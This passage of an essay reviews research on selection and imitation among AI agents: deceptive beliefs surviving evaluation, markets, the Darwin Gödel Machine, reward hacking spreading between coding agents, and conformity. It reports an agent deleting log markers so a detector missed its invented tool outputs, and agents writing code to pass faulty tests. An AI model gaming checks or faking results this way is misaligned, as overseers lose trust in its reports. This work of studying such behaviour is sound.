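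The outcome depends mostly on ρ (rho), the correlation between signal and value. In the simplest version, if ρ is 0, a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start and about 35% are by the end, because selection favours good signals whether or not the beliefs behind them are harmful. If ρ is 1, no belief is deceptive. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the average true value of the final models rises from about −0.03 to 0.40, but their test scores stay between 0.39 and 0.43, so an evaluator who saw only the scores could not tell whether the test tracked true value.

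Eicher next drew the beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs have high signals and high values on average, neutral beliefs are low on both, and deceptive beliefs have signals as high as the benign ones but harmful values. Deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population when their cluster had a weight of 10%, which Eicher calls troubling, and about 55% when it had a weight of 50%.

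But the rise from 10% to 32% compares two different quantities. The 10% is the weight of one cluster, whereas the 32% is the share of all beliefs that have a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster they came from. The clusters overlap, and with the listed settings about 31% of the neutral beliefs and 8% of the benign ones also meet that definition. If the simulation rescales the three weights to add up to one, about 30% of all beliefs are deceptive at the start, and the share rises by only about two percentage points. The simulation is better evidence that a test with this blind spot fails to remove deceptive beliefs than that it makes them three times as common.

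Eicher also tried several remedies and compared each with an unchanged baseline. Steadily improving the evaluators' ability to tell good beliefs from harmful ones cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' average true value when used alone. The best result came from combining both changes with mutation, which randomly swaps a few beliefs in each new copy. This combination cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value, while test scores barely changed.

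Eicher attributes this to synergy among the three remedies, but didn't test them in pairs. In the settings listed in the earlier write-up, the combined version also had broader test coverage, more frequent updates and a higher target for the evaluators' accuracy than the single-remedy versions. Some of its advantage may come from those differences.

Mutation probably helps because the population never exceeds 300. Models that leave no copies disappear, and without mutation their combinations of beliefs are lost too, so an evaluator who improves later has fewer models to choose from. Keeping at least one running copy of each original model might serve the same purpose, because the models that the earlier test undervalued would still be there to copy.

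## Two experimental populations, one that removes losers and one that keeps every agent

Harris and Eicher studied selection among programs and beliefs that existed only as numbers in a model. Other researchers have studied selection among working language-model agents. In one experiment, altered copies of profitable agents replaced those that went bankrupt. In another, nearly every agent that worked stayed in an archive and could produce offspring at any time. Both populations changed a great deal, but neither experiment measured how much of the change depended on removing agents.

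### A market that replaces bankrupt agents

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, ran markets of 20 agents for 25 rounds. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. Each round they all received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy condition, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In the token condition, there was no fine for errors, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word).

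An agent left the population when its balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced it by choosing one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having the model rewrite that survivor's system prompt with some variation. The rewriting instructions didn't mention the market. The agents had no memory, and nobody told them how the payments worked or whether their answers were right, so they couldn't have planned to stay in the population.

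A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times, and the table gives the averages.

| | Accuracy condition | Token condition | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first and last round | 37%, 94% | 37%, 10% | 38%, 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first and last round | 312, 443 | 309, 160 | 310, 383 |
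| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 a round to fines, and one that writes 309 tokens loses 209 a round to the token charge, so both go bankrupt in about five rounds. By the last round, an agent with average performance would earn 70 a round in the accuracy condition but still lose 60 a round in the token condition, which helps explain why bankruptcies were more frequent in the token condition.

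The changes in the neutral condition were not statistically significant with only ten runs, but they may be real. A model asked to vary a prompt may tend to add instructions to work carefully, which would raise accuracy without any selection. An earlier experiment with a donor game had no neutral condition, so it couldn't rule out such a bias. In the Price equation, this bias belongs to the transmission term. Some of the rise from 37% to 94% in the accuracy condition may therefore be due to rewriting, although that condition had only about 19 rewritten prompts per run, against about 50 in the neutral one. Its final accuracy was still significantly higher than in the neutral condition, but its token use was not. In the token condition, both measures ended far below the neutral ones, so selection there outweighed any opposite effect of rewriting.

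The neutral and token conditions replaced agents at almost the same rate, but about five more founding lineages survived in the neutral condition. Random replacement alone ended 13 of the 20 lineages. The token charge ended most of the others, and in eight of the ten token runs the whole final population descended from a single founder.

### Why accuracy fell when errors cost nothing

The model is much better at long multiplication when it writes out the steps. Among the 1,751 agents, the correlation between average token use and accuracy was 0.82, and it was about as strong within each condition. The token charge favoured prompts with lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and agents with those prompts mostly guessed. The fines favoured prompts with lines such as "Double-check your calculations". Accuracy fell in the token condition because it was correlated with token use, which affected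 copying. A taste for flattery can spread among skilled programmers through the same kind of correlation.

Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they expected this link, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common such links are. Many AI services do charge by the token or limit output, and in some kinds of work nobody checks the answers.

Paying only for correct answers would not have reversed the result. At 100 per correct answer, an agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94% of the time loses 349 a round, while one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10% of the time loses 150. Checking the work would favor the accurate agent only if customers paid more than about 337 per correct answer.

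### How much removal adds

In this experiment, success affects both which agents are removed and which are copied. A simplified version separates these effects. Suppose 15 of 20 agents are losers and every new agent is a faithful copy of a winner. One policy replaces two losers each round. The other adds two copies each round and removes no agents.

| Round | Losers if two are replaced each round | Losers if two winners are added each round |
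|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| 4 | 7 of 20 (35%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
| 8 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 36 (42%) |
| 25 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 70 (21%) |

If winners are right 94% of the time and losers 18%, average accuracy starts at 37%, as in the experiment. It reaches 94% by the eighth round when losers are replaced, but if no agent is removed, it is 62% by then and 78% after 25 rounds. Copying alone therefore produces 41 of the 57 points of improvement by the end, but much more slowly. At the accuracy condition's actual rate of 0.74 new agents a round, accuracy without removal would reach only 64%.

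The difference also depends on how fast the population can grow. If the number of new copies each round were 10% of the population instead of a fixed two, the losers would make up 7% of the population after 25 rounds, and average accuracy would be 89%. The population would then be 217 agents, so this policy would need almost eleven times as much compute as replacement. In every version without removal, the same 15 losers remain and still give wrong answers when asked.

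### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, comes close to adding agents without removing any. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from its archive. A second language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes an improvement. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and this child takes a coding test. If the child can still edit code, it joins the archive permanently.

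The system picks parents at random, with chances in proportion to this weight:

**weight = 1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + children)**

The first factor rises steeply as the agent's score, the fraction of test tasks it solves, approaches and passes one half. The second factor falls as the agent has more working children.

| Score | Working children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.047 |
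| 50% | 0 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.100 |
| 50% | 10 | 0.045 |

A new agent that solves half the tasks is about ten times as likely to become a parent as a new agent that solves a fifth of them, but after ten children it is slightly less likely to be chosen than the weaker agent with none. If both stay in the archive for a long time, the better one ends up with only about three times as many children, because the number of children grows with the square root of the factor based on score. The penalty for having children applies to each agent and not to its lineage. Each child starts with no children of its own, so a successful lineage can still fill most of the archive. Every agent keeps some chance of being a parent except those with a perfect score, which the rule excludes.

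The archive does not keep every agent. In the run on SWE-bench, a test made from real software problems on GitHub, the system discarded about half of the new agents because they could no longer edit code. The agents it kept were mostly stored files that ran only when they took a test or edited a child. The parent rule determines each agent's share of reproduction, but its share of running copies may be zero for most of the experiment.

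The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot test, which covers several programming languages. These 2025 results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini. Many of the gains came from better tools and routines. For example, one agent replaced single passages in a file, whereas earlier agents had rewritten the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and chose the best one. The next table compares the system with three variants on smaller sets of tasks.

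| Version | Best score on SWE-bench | Best score on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Any archived agent can be a parent | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, and the newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the bottom row's variant, each working child replaces its parent even if it is worse, so there is no selection on score and the result is not evidence against removing losers. The second row is a better test of removal, because a system that always breeds from the best agent would produce the same offspring if it deleted all the others. The gap between the first two rows therefore estimates what the weaker agents contribute by staying available as parents. On Polyglot the gap looks reliable, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation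 of 2.3 points. It is less certain on SWE-bench, because the full system's 50% comes from a single run.

In *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, Rong He (2026) reanalysed the public logs to test whether the system's edits fix the failures that prompted them. Of the 145 edits that could be tested, 12 fixed the failure, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The average edit in the main SWE-bench run raised the score by only 1.1 points, but individual edits raised or lowered it by widely varying amounts.

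Rong He then simulated the system with edits that helped as often as they hurt. The best score in the simulated runs had a median of 51%, close to the actual 50%, and nine in ten runs ended between 37% and 65%. The system reached 39.7% when it always bred from the best agent, which is within that range, so its lower score on SWE-bench could be luck. Without an archive, the simulated median was 24%, against an actual 23%. The simulation's settings came from the same logs, so it shows only that selection among undirected changes would be enough to explain the rise. Such selection also requires children to resemble their parents, and on average about 65% of a difference in score between two parents reappeared between their children.

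All these figures describe the best agent in the archive. A population that keeps every member can have an excellent best member and a mediocre average, as in the market above, where winners score 94% and the average is 78%. Only the best agent matters to a developer who wants to release one good coding agent, but the average and the spread would also matter if all the archived agents were in use.

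### Cheating and outdated scores

Zhang and colleagues found no sign of cheating in the main coding runs, but they did find it when they used the system for another purpose. With very long inputs, the model sometimes wrote that it had run a test and that the test had passed, when it had not run anything. The researchers scored agents on how well they prevented this. The agent's code logged special markers whenever it used a tool. When the model invented a tool's output, it tended to imitate these markers in its own text, and the researchers' detector looked for the imitations.

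One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the detector found nothing even though the invented outputs continued. Another agent reached 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, partly by deleting invented output from the text. The detector's code was hidden from the agents, and such cheating was more common when agents could see the code.

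The parent rule gives an agent that cheats undetected an advantage. In the coding runs, an agent that scored 90% by cheating would be about twice as likely to become a parent as an honest agent with 50% and the same number of children. A cheating agent that scored 100% would have no further children, but only because the rule excludes perfect scorers on the assumption that they need no improvement. However, permanent storage let the researchers trace which edit had removed the markers.

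A kept agent can also go unused when it is needed. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly optimize programs that check permissions before they act. One optimization stored the result of a check and reused it, which was safe under the original rules. The researchers then changed the rules so that someone further up could withdraw a permission without the program detecting it. They ran 48 histories with archive software that included the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for choosing parents and updating the archive.

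In 22 of the 48 histories, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because of its old score, even though each of those archives contained a correct alternative. When the researchers updated the scores under the new rules, the system selected correct programs in all 48, judged by the original tests. Three of the 48 still showed unsafe behaviour in a separate set of tests. An archive that keeps minority designs protects against a change in conditions only if someone tests the designs again.

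Later systems have kept the archive and changed other parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to propose improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite that procedure too, and ran each version five times. The median score of the best agents rose from 0 to 0.71 at predicting which papers a conference would accept, and from 0.06 to 0.37 at designing rewards to train a simulated robot. The starting score of 0 was partly due to the first agent's answers being in the wrong format. When each new agent replaced its predecessor, the medians were 0 and 0.12, though with wide margins of error. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) adds hybrids that combine material from different lineages, which Harris's branching tree doesn't allow, so a useful or bad trait can spread to lineages that never evolved it.

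### A simulation of reproduction without deaths

Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, describes a simulated world that seems to fit this subject because "all agents survive but not all reproduce". Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved around a grid, gathered food and could trade, fight or send messages. Eight could also propose to have offspring, and the other eight could accept or refuse. Pasichnyk reports that aggression disappeared, with no attacks over 40 turns, whereas agents in a comparison run without reproduction attacked 76 times.

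The study's results don't match its description. Three offspring brought the number of agents to 19, but only 12 were alive at the end. Food was easy to get, but reproducing took a lot of it. An agent that received a proposal lost 12 units of food even if it refused, so courtship may have starved some agents.

The agents didn't inherit any behaviour either. Each offspring received six numbers for traits such as strength and speed, averaged from its parents with some random variation. It did not receive a strategy or a distinctive prompt, and the same model made every agent's decisions. The founders refrained from attacks from the first turn, before any offspring existed, so selection can't explain the peace, which was the agents' response to their situation.

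It isn't clear which part of the situation mattered, because the comparison run had the same food costs but a larger grid, 20 more turns and no option to send messages or reproduce. A second comparison run gave a similar result, with 85 attacks, but only one run included reproduction. The study suggests that changing incentives can alter behaviour at once without changing who is in the population. An observer who saw only that attacks had stopped might mistake this for selection.

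Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, simulated hunter-gatherers whose offspring always inherited a parent's moral type. Prompts made each agent care about itself alone, its kin, those who reciprocate, or everyone. The selfish type survived to the end of only 4 of the 20 runs, compared with 12 for the type that cared about everyone. But every run began with only two agents of each type, so a type could easily die out by chance. Agents also starved, aged and killed one another, and the study doesn't show whether selfish agents would have become less common through slower reproduction alone.

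### Prompts, coding skill and values

A system prompt can give an agent a value, if a value is a stable disposition that shows in what the agent does. In the hunter-gatherer simulation, another model that saw only the agents' behaviour identified their moral type correctly 89% of the time. Agents in the token market consistently favoured short answers, and their copies tended to do the same. But such a value is easy to remove, because all the agents share the same weights and replacing the prompt replaces the disposition.

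Low accuracy is further from being a value. The agents in the token market gave wrong answers because they followed instructions that left them unable to find the right ones, not because they preferred wrong answers, and they never learned that they had failed. The result still matters to customers, who get bad answers whatever the cause, but it doesn't show that a market can make agents indifferent to the truth.

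An agent could use coding skill for many different ends, so a rise from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench is no evidence of what the later agents would do with a customer's password. The agent that disabled the detector comes closer to being evidence about values, because it improved a measure at the expense of the task. But that was one edit in one run, and nobody tested whether the agent or its descendants would cheat elsewhere.

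Some evidence suggests that the pursuit of skill can also change dispositions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that agents can become less safe as they train themselves, accumulate memories or revise their tools and routines. When agents built on one Qwen model turned outside software into their own tools, they refused unsafe software only 7% of the time. Adding an instruction to check for safety beforehand raised this to 69%. A population selected for fast tool-building might well lose such an instruction, since the checks take time and a coding test gives no credit for them.

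## Agents that imitate one another

In the market that replaced bankrupt agents and in the archive of coding agents, a disposition spread when a new agent started with a successful agent's prompt or code. Dispositions can also spread between existing agents, if one reads another's work or takes its advice and then behaves the same way. Suppose 30 of 100 running agents give cautious answers, and 20 of those 30 pick up a bolder manner from the other agents. All 100 agents are still running, but only 10 are cautious. Keeping every agent therefore doesn't guarantee that every value survives, because an agent can lose a value and keep running. Personas that users pass on from chat to chat spread in a similar way.

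### Whom to copy, and how well

Cultural evolution research treats changes in what people learn from one another as an evolutionary process. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose 1985 book helped found the modern field, define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others of their species by teaching, imitation and similar means. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich calls learning social whenever other individuals influence it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007). An agent that reads a teammate's code before writing its own is learning socially by this definition.

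People rarely copy at random. They may copy whoever is most successful or most prestigious, though prestige is only a rough guide to success. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* likens copying the successful to natural selection and more random copying to genetic drift.

Agents may also copy the majority. *Conformity in mate choice* gives Boyd and Richerson's strict definition, under which a conformist is more likely to adopt the majority's behaviour than someone who copies a random individual. If 60% of agents double-check their work, a random copier has a 60% chance of picking up the habit, and a conformist might have a 70% chance. Conformity makes common habits more common whether or not they are useful.

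Copying can also change a rule or a recipe, because someone who passes it on rebuilds it from memory and may alter it in a predictable direction. For example, if every agent that passes on a rule about generosity makes it one percentage point more generous, the rule gains ten points in ten retellings, even if generosity brings no advantage. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a long debate about how much of culture comes from such built-in biases and how much from faithful copying of whatever works best.

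### The imitation formula

The standard formula for copying the successful is the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, borrowed from physics. Agent i looks at another agent, j, and copies it with this probability:

**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ)))**

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are the two agents' payoffs, and β sets how much payoffs affect the chance of copying. If β is zero, that chance is always one half. If β is very large, agents almost always copy a peer who earns more and almost never copy one who earns less.

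Suppose half of 1,000 agents hold a value that earns them 0.6, and the other half hold one that earns 0.4. In each round, every agent looks at one randomly chosen peer. In the first round, about 250 lower earners look at a higher earner, and about 250 higher earners look at a lower earner. If β is 1, 55% of those lower earners (137 agents) switch to the higher-earning value, and 45% of those higher earners (113 agents) switch to the lower-earning one. The higher-earning value therefore gains about 25 holders.

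| β | Chance of copying a peer who earns 0.2 more | Chance of copying a peer who earns 0.2 less | Gain of the better-paid value in one round, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | none |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 48.8% | 0.6 points |
| 1 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 2.5 points |
| 4 | 69.0% | 31.0% | 9.5 points |

If the payoffs stay constant and β is 1, the value with the higher payoff takes about 44 rounds to go from 10% of the population to 90%. Its share grows in the same way as when operators make extra copies of one type, except that here each agent that adopts this value gives up the other one.

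### Hundreds of assistants in three games

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to 512 simulated users with AI assistants. Each user chose one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be either Collective or Selfish. The models had written strategies for both instructions in advance and turned them into short programs, which played the games.

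The assistants played 20 rounds in anonymous groups and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. Everyone earns 2 units a round if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but a contributor gets back only half of its unit in a group of 4 and about 3% of it in a group of 64. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 units if at least half of the group give up one unit each. In the common pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, and heavy harvesting brings in twice as much but leaves less to regrow.

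After four games, each user looked at one other user's payoff and copied that user's model and instruction with the probability in the formula. Payoffs ran from 0 to 1, and β was set to 1. In each generation, the model and the instruction also each had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. For each game and group size, Willis and colleagues ran 100 populations for 2,000 generations. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations, with welfare measured from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%).

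| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If payoffs had made no difference, Collective users would have averaged 50%. Selection therefore strongly favoured Selfish users in the large groups and was weaker in two of the games with small groups. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because some small groups consist entirely of Collective users, who then earn so much that others copy them. If half of all users are Collective, the chance that a random group is entirely Collective is 1 in 16 for a group of 4 and about 1 in 18 quintillion for a group of 64.

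An assistant's instruction only imperfectly predicts its behaviour. In the common pool game with groups of 4, 41% of users ended up with a Selfish Gemini, yet welfare was 91%, because Gemini's strategies preserved the resource in small groups under either instruction. If a value is what an agent's behaviour favours, many of these nominally selfish assistants did not have very selfish values.

No user left the population, and random changes kept bringing back instructions that had become rare. The result therefore doesn't require removing anyone, but it does depend on users caring only about payoffs, since Willis and colleagues left out brand loyalty and switching costs. When they tried other values of β, large groups still had the greater risk of poor outcomes.

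Language-model agents need not follow a fixed formula for imitation. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), simple rule-based agents copied the settings of higher earners, but the language-model agents adapted by observing outcomes and voting on shared norms. The norms they settled on depended partly on the leanings of the underlying model.

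### The donor game

An earlier experiment shows how hard it can be to separate success from retelling. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a donor game. Each agent started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents formed new pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice the amount given. Donors could see how the recipient had treated its last partner, how that partner had behaved before, and so on for up to three rounds back.

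The six richest agents continued to the next generation, and six new ones replaced the rest. Each new agent read the survivors' strategies and scores and was told to adapt this advice into its own strategy. Over ten generations, average wealth rose in groups built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly with GPT-4o. These 2024 models are now old, and each had only five runs. Two of the five Claude runs failed to develop cooperation. Their first generations gave away 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50% to 54% in the three that succeeded, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

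Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. The models may simply have shifted the advice in opposite directions when they rewrote it, so the results may not be due to generous agents doing well and others learning from them. Suppose agents give 50% on average, the survivors give 52% and the newcomers 58%. The next generation's average is 55%, and only two of the five points gained come from selection. In six generations of Claude's best run and two of GPT-4o's, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted. Selection may therefore have helped, but Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect as quite weak, and they had no neutral condition like that of Pilgrim and colleagues to settle whether it did.

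The rule that discards half the agents matters less than it seems, because all the agents in a run used the same model and differed from one generation to the next mainly in a one-sentence strategy. If the experimenters had kept each loser and asked it to write a new strategy from the winners' advice, the next generation would have had much the same mix of strategies. When agents differ only in their instructions, replacing an agent can have the same effect as changing its instructions.

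Later experiments with newer models have produced mixed results. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Four models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, and successful types spread through populations of 12 until only one type was left. When the types started in equal numbers and played without errors, the cooperative type won most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had come last in the donor game.

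This advantage was fragile. When aggressive agents started with 8 of the 12 places and a tenth of all moves went wrong at random, aggression won 52% to 77% of the time, compared with the 67% expected by chance. Zúñiga Bolívar treats the conflict with the results of Willis and colleagues as an open question. Part of the answer may be that a player in a two-player game can punish the one who cheated it, while a player in an anonymous group of 64 can punish a cheat only by withdrawing cooperation from everybody.

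### Following the majority

Conformity can keep a population in a state that its members wouldn't reach by themselves. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told an agent what opinions the others in its population held, asked which of two opinions it supported, and then repeated this with another agent picked at random. The agents had no memory and earned nothing. For nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted the chance of choosing the first opinion well in almost every case:

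**P = ½ (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))**

Here m is the first opinion's share minus the second's, β is the strength of the majority's influence (not the β of the Fermi rule), and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

Suppose β is 2 and h is −0.1, so the agents lean slightly towards the second opinion. A population that starts evenly divided moves to the second opinion. But if the first opinion starts with more than about 60% of the agents, its share tends to grow until it levels off at about 96%, even though every agent leans the other way. Chance can eventually reverse this in a finite population, but that may take a very long time. With a stronger leaning, only the preferred opinion is stable. A stable majority against the model's own leaning was possible for more than 60% of the opinion pairs in Google's Gemma 3 27B and about 30% in ChatGPT.

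De Marzo and colleagues call such a majority misaligned, meaning only that it goes against the agents' own leaning. In experiments that involved no payoffs, they also tested the effect of agents that never changed their opinion. When 35 of these agents joined a population of 50 ordinary ones and were later removed, the ordinary agents kept the newcomers' opinion on a question about gender and biological sex. On energy, 225 stubborn agents could not permanently turn a population away from renewables.

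### Cheating among 20,000 agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from one another. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, about 16,000 of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed that test. An agent could act honestly by submitting a correct program anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer, though its instructions forbade this.

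Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. A follow-up experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

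Many agents still cheated after the cheat was rejected. When the file included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheat, 68% of agents cheated, down from 96%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. After a teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted in the file.

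Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Some of the agents that cheated may have thought of it independently, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, with no cheat to copy. On the networks' second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

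Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found almost the reverse in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), which used other versions of the models and a different kind of cheat. After seeing ten programs from a cheating agent, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 0.4%. A low cheating rate in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model family generally resists bad examples.

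Values seem to spread less easily through open persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied goals and ideologies that agents urge on one another. Harmful ones spread less readily than benign ones, the most advanced models were mostly less susceptible, and a short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune.

### Selection, contagion or both

A habit spreads by contagion if contact is enough to pass it on, and by selection if it spreads because of its success. Cheating never earned Vaid's agents more copies, compute or work, so there was no selection among agents. There was some selection among habits, since agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted". But 68% still cheated after the audit had reversed the acceptance, many times the rate among agents working alone, so most of the spread didn't depend on the cheat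 still being accepted.

Vaid offers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the file may show agents a method that works when every honest attempt fails. The experiments support both to some degree. A working cheat with no name attached raised cheating among lone agents from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, so the method alone had an effect. The sentence about acceptance raised cheating even when there was no method to copy.

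The selection that Hu and colleagues describe acts on pieces of code. In some of their experiments, each agent passed on only programs that the test had accepted, and the next agent used k of them as examples. When cheats are rare, their share of the accepted programs is multiplied at each step by:

**R = kθ₁ / u₀**

Here θ₁ is the chance that an agent cheats successfully after seeing exactly one cheat among its k examples, and u₀ is its success rate when it sees none. With five examples and a θ₁ of 10%, R is 0.625 if agents solve 80% of the tasks, and cheating dies out. If they solve only 40%, R is 1.25, and cheating roughly doubles every three steps. The agents are equally willing to copy in both cases, but fewer honest programs pass on hard tasks, so cheats make up a larger share of the examples. In some chains built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the comments that justified the cheat also became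 more common and more persuasive as agents rewrote the code, which may have helped cheating spread.

Hu and colleagues also found selection among agents. They asked a coordinating agent to assign each task to one of four coders, based on the coders' records and costs. Several coordinators chose a cheating coder more often than an honest version of the same coder, because its record of passed tests looked better. The cheating coder therefore got a larger share of the work, even though the other three stayed available. If the coders also read one another's code, this selection would speed up contagion by exposing more of them to cheating.

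An experiment could separate contagion from selection among agents by varying whether cheating brings an agent more work and whether agents can see one another's code. The cause would be contagion if cheating spread only where code was visible, and selection if cheating agents took a growing share of the work even where code was hidden. Researchers would also need a neutral condition with random rewards.

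They would also have to check whether the habit lasts. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared with the conversation, so the habit is more like a response to circumstances than a stable value. The habit might last longer if developers kept the conversation as permanent memory or trained later models on the accepted code, which Vaid leaves as an open problem.

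Removing the agent that started a habit may not end the habit. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, the opinion that stubborn agents had introduced remained after those agents left. In Vaid's teams, the cheat stayed in the shared file, where others could read it, even after a reviewer had rejected it. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting the cheat from the file would stop it from spreading.

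## Families of open-weight models

Whole models spread through shared files too. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and upload the result, and the original usually stays available. Most of this happens on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. According to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*, the repository grew from 2.43 million public models in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. About 86% of these models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% account for 99.2% of all downloads. Most models there have lost nearly all their share of use or never had any, even though no one deleted them.

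### How models descend from one another

A family begins with a base model, which a developer such as Alibaba or Meta trains from scratch. Other people then make descendants, often by fine-tuning the base model, which may change its behaviour greatly. They can also add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely so that it fits on a smaller computer, and the compressed copy should behave much like its parent. Merging combines two or more models into one.

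Uploaders can name a model's parent with a tag in the metadata on the model's page. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used these tags to build family trees from 1.86 million models. One tree, which starts with an IBM model, has 147 members in five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, 13 of them compressed copies, and only two of the 18 have children of their own. Some lines in other trees run to nearly 40 generations. The trees leave out any descendant whose uploader didn't name a parent, and they treat different sizes of the same release as unrelated.

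Descendants account for much of the use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from a base model received 21% of downloads, models given a further round of general training received 16%, and compressed copies received 4%.

### What passes from parent to child

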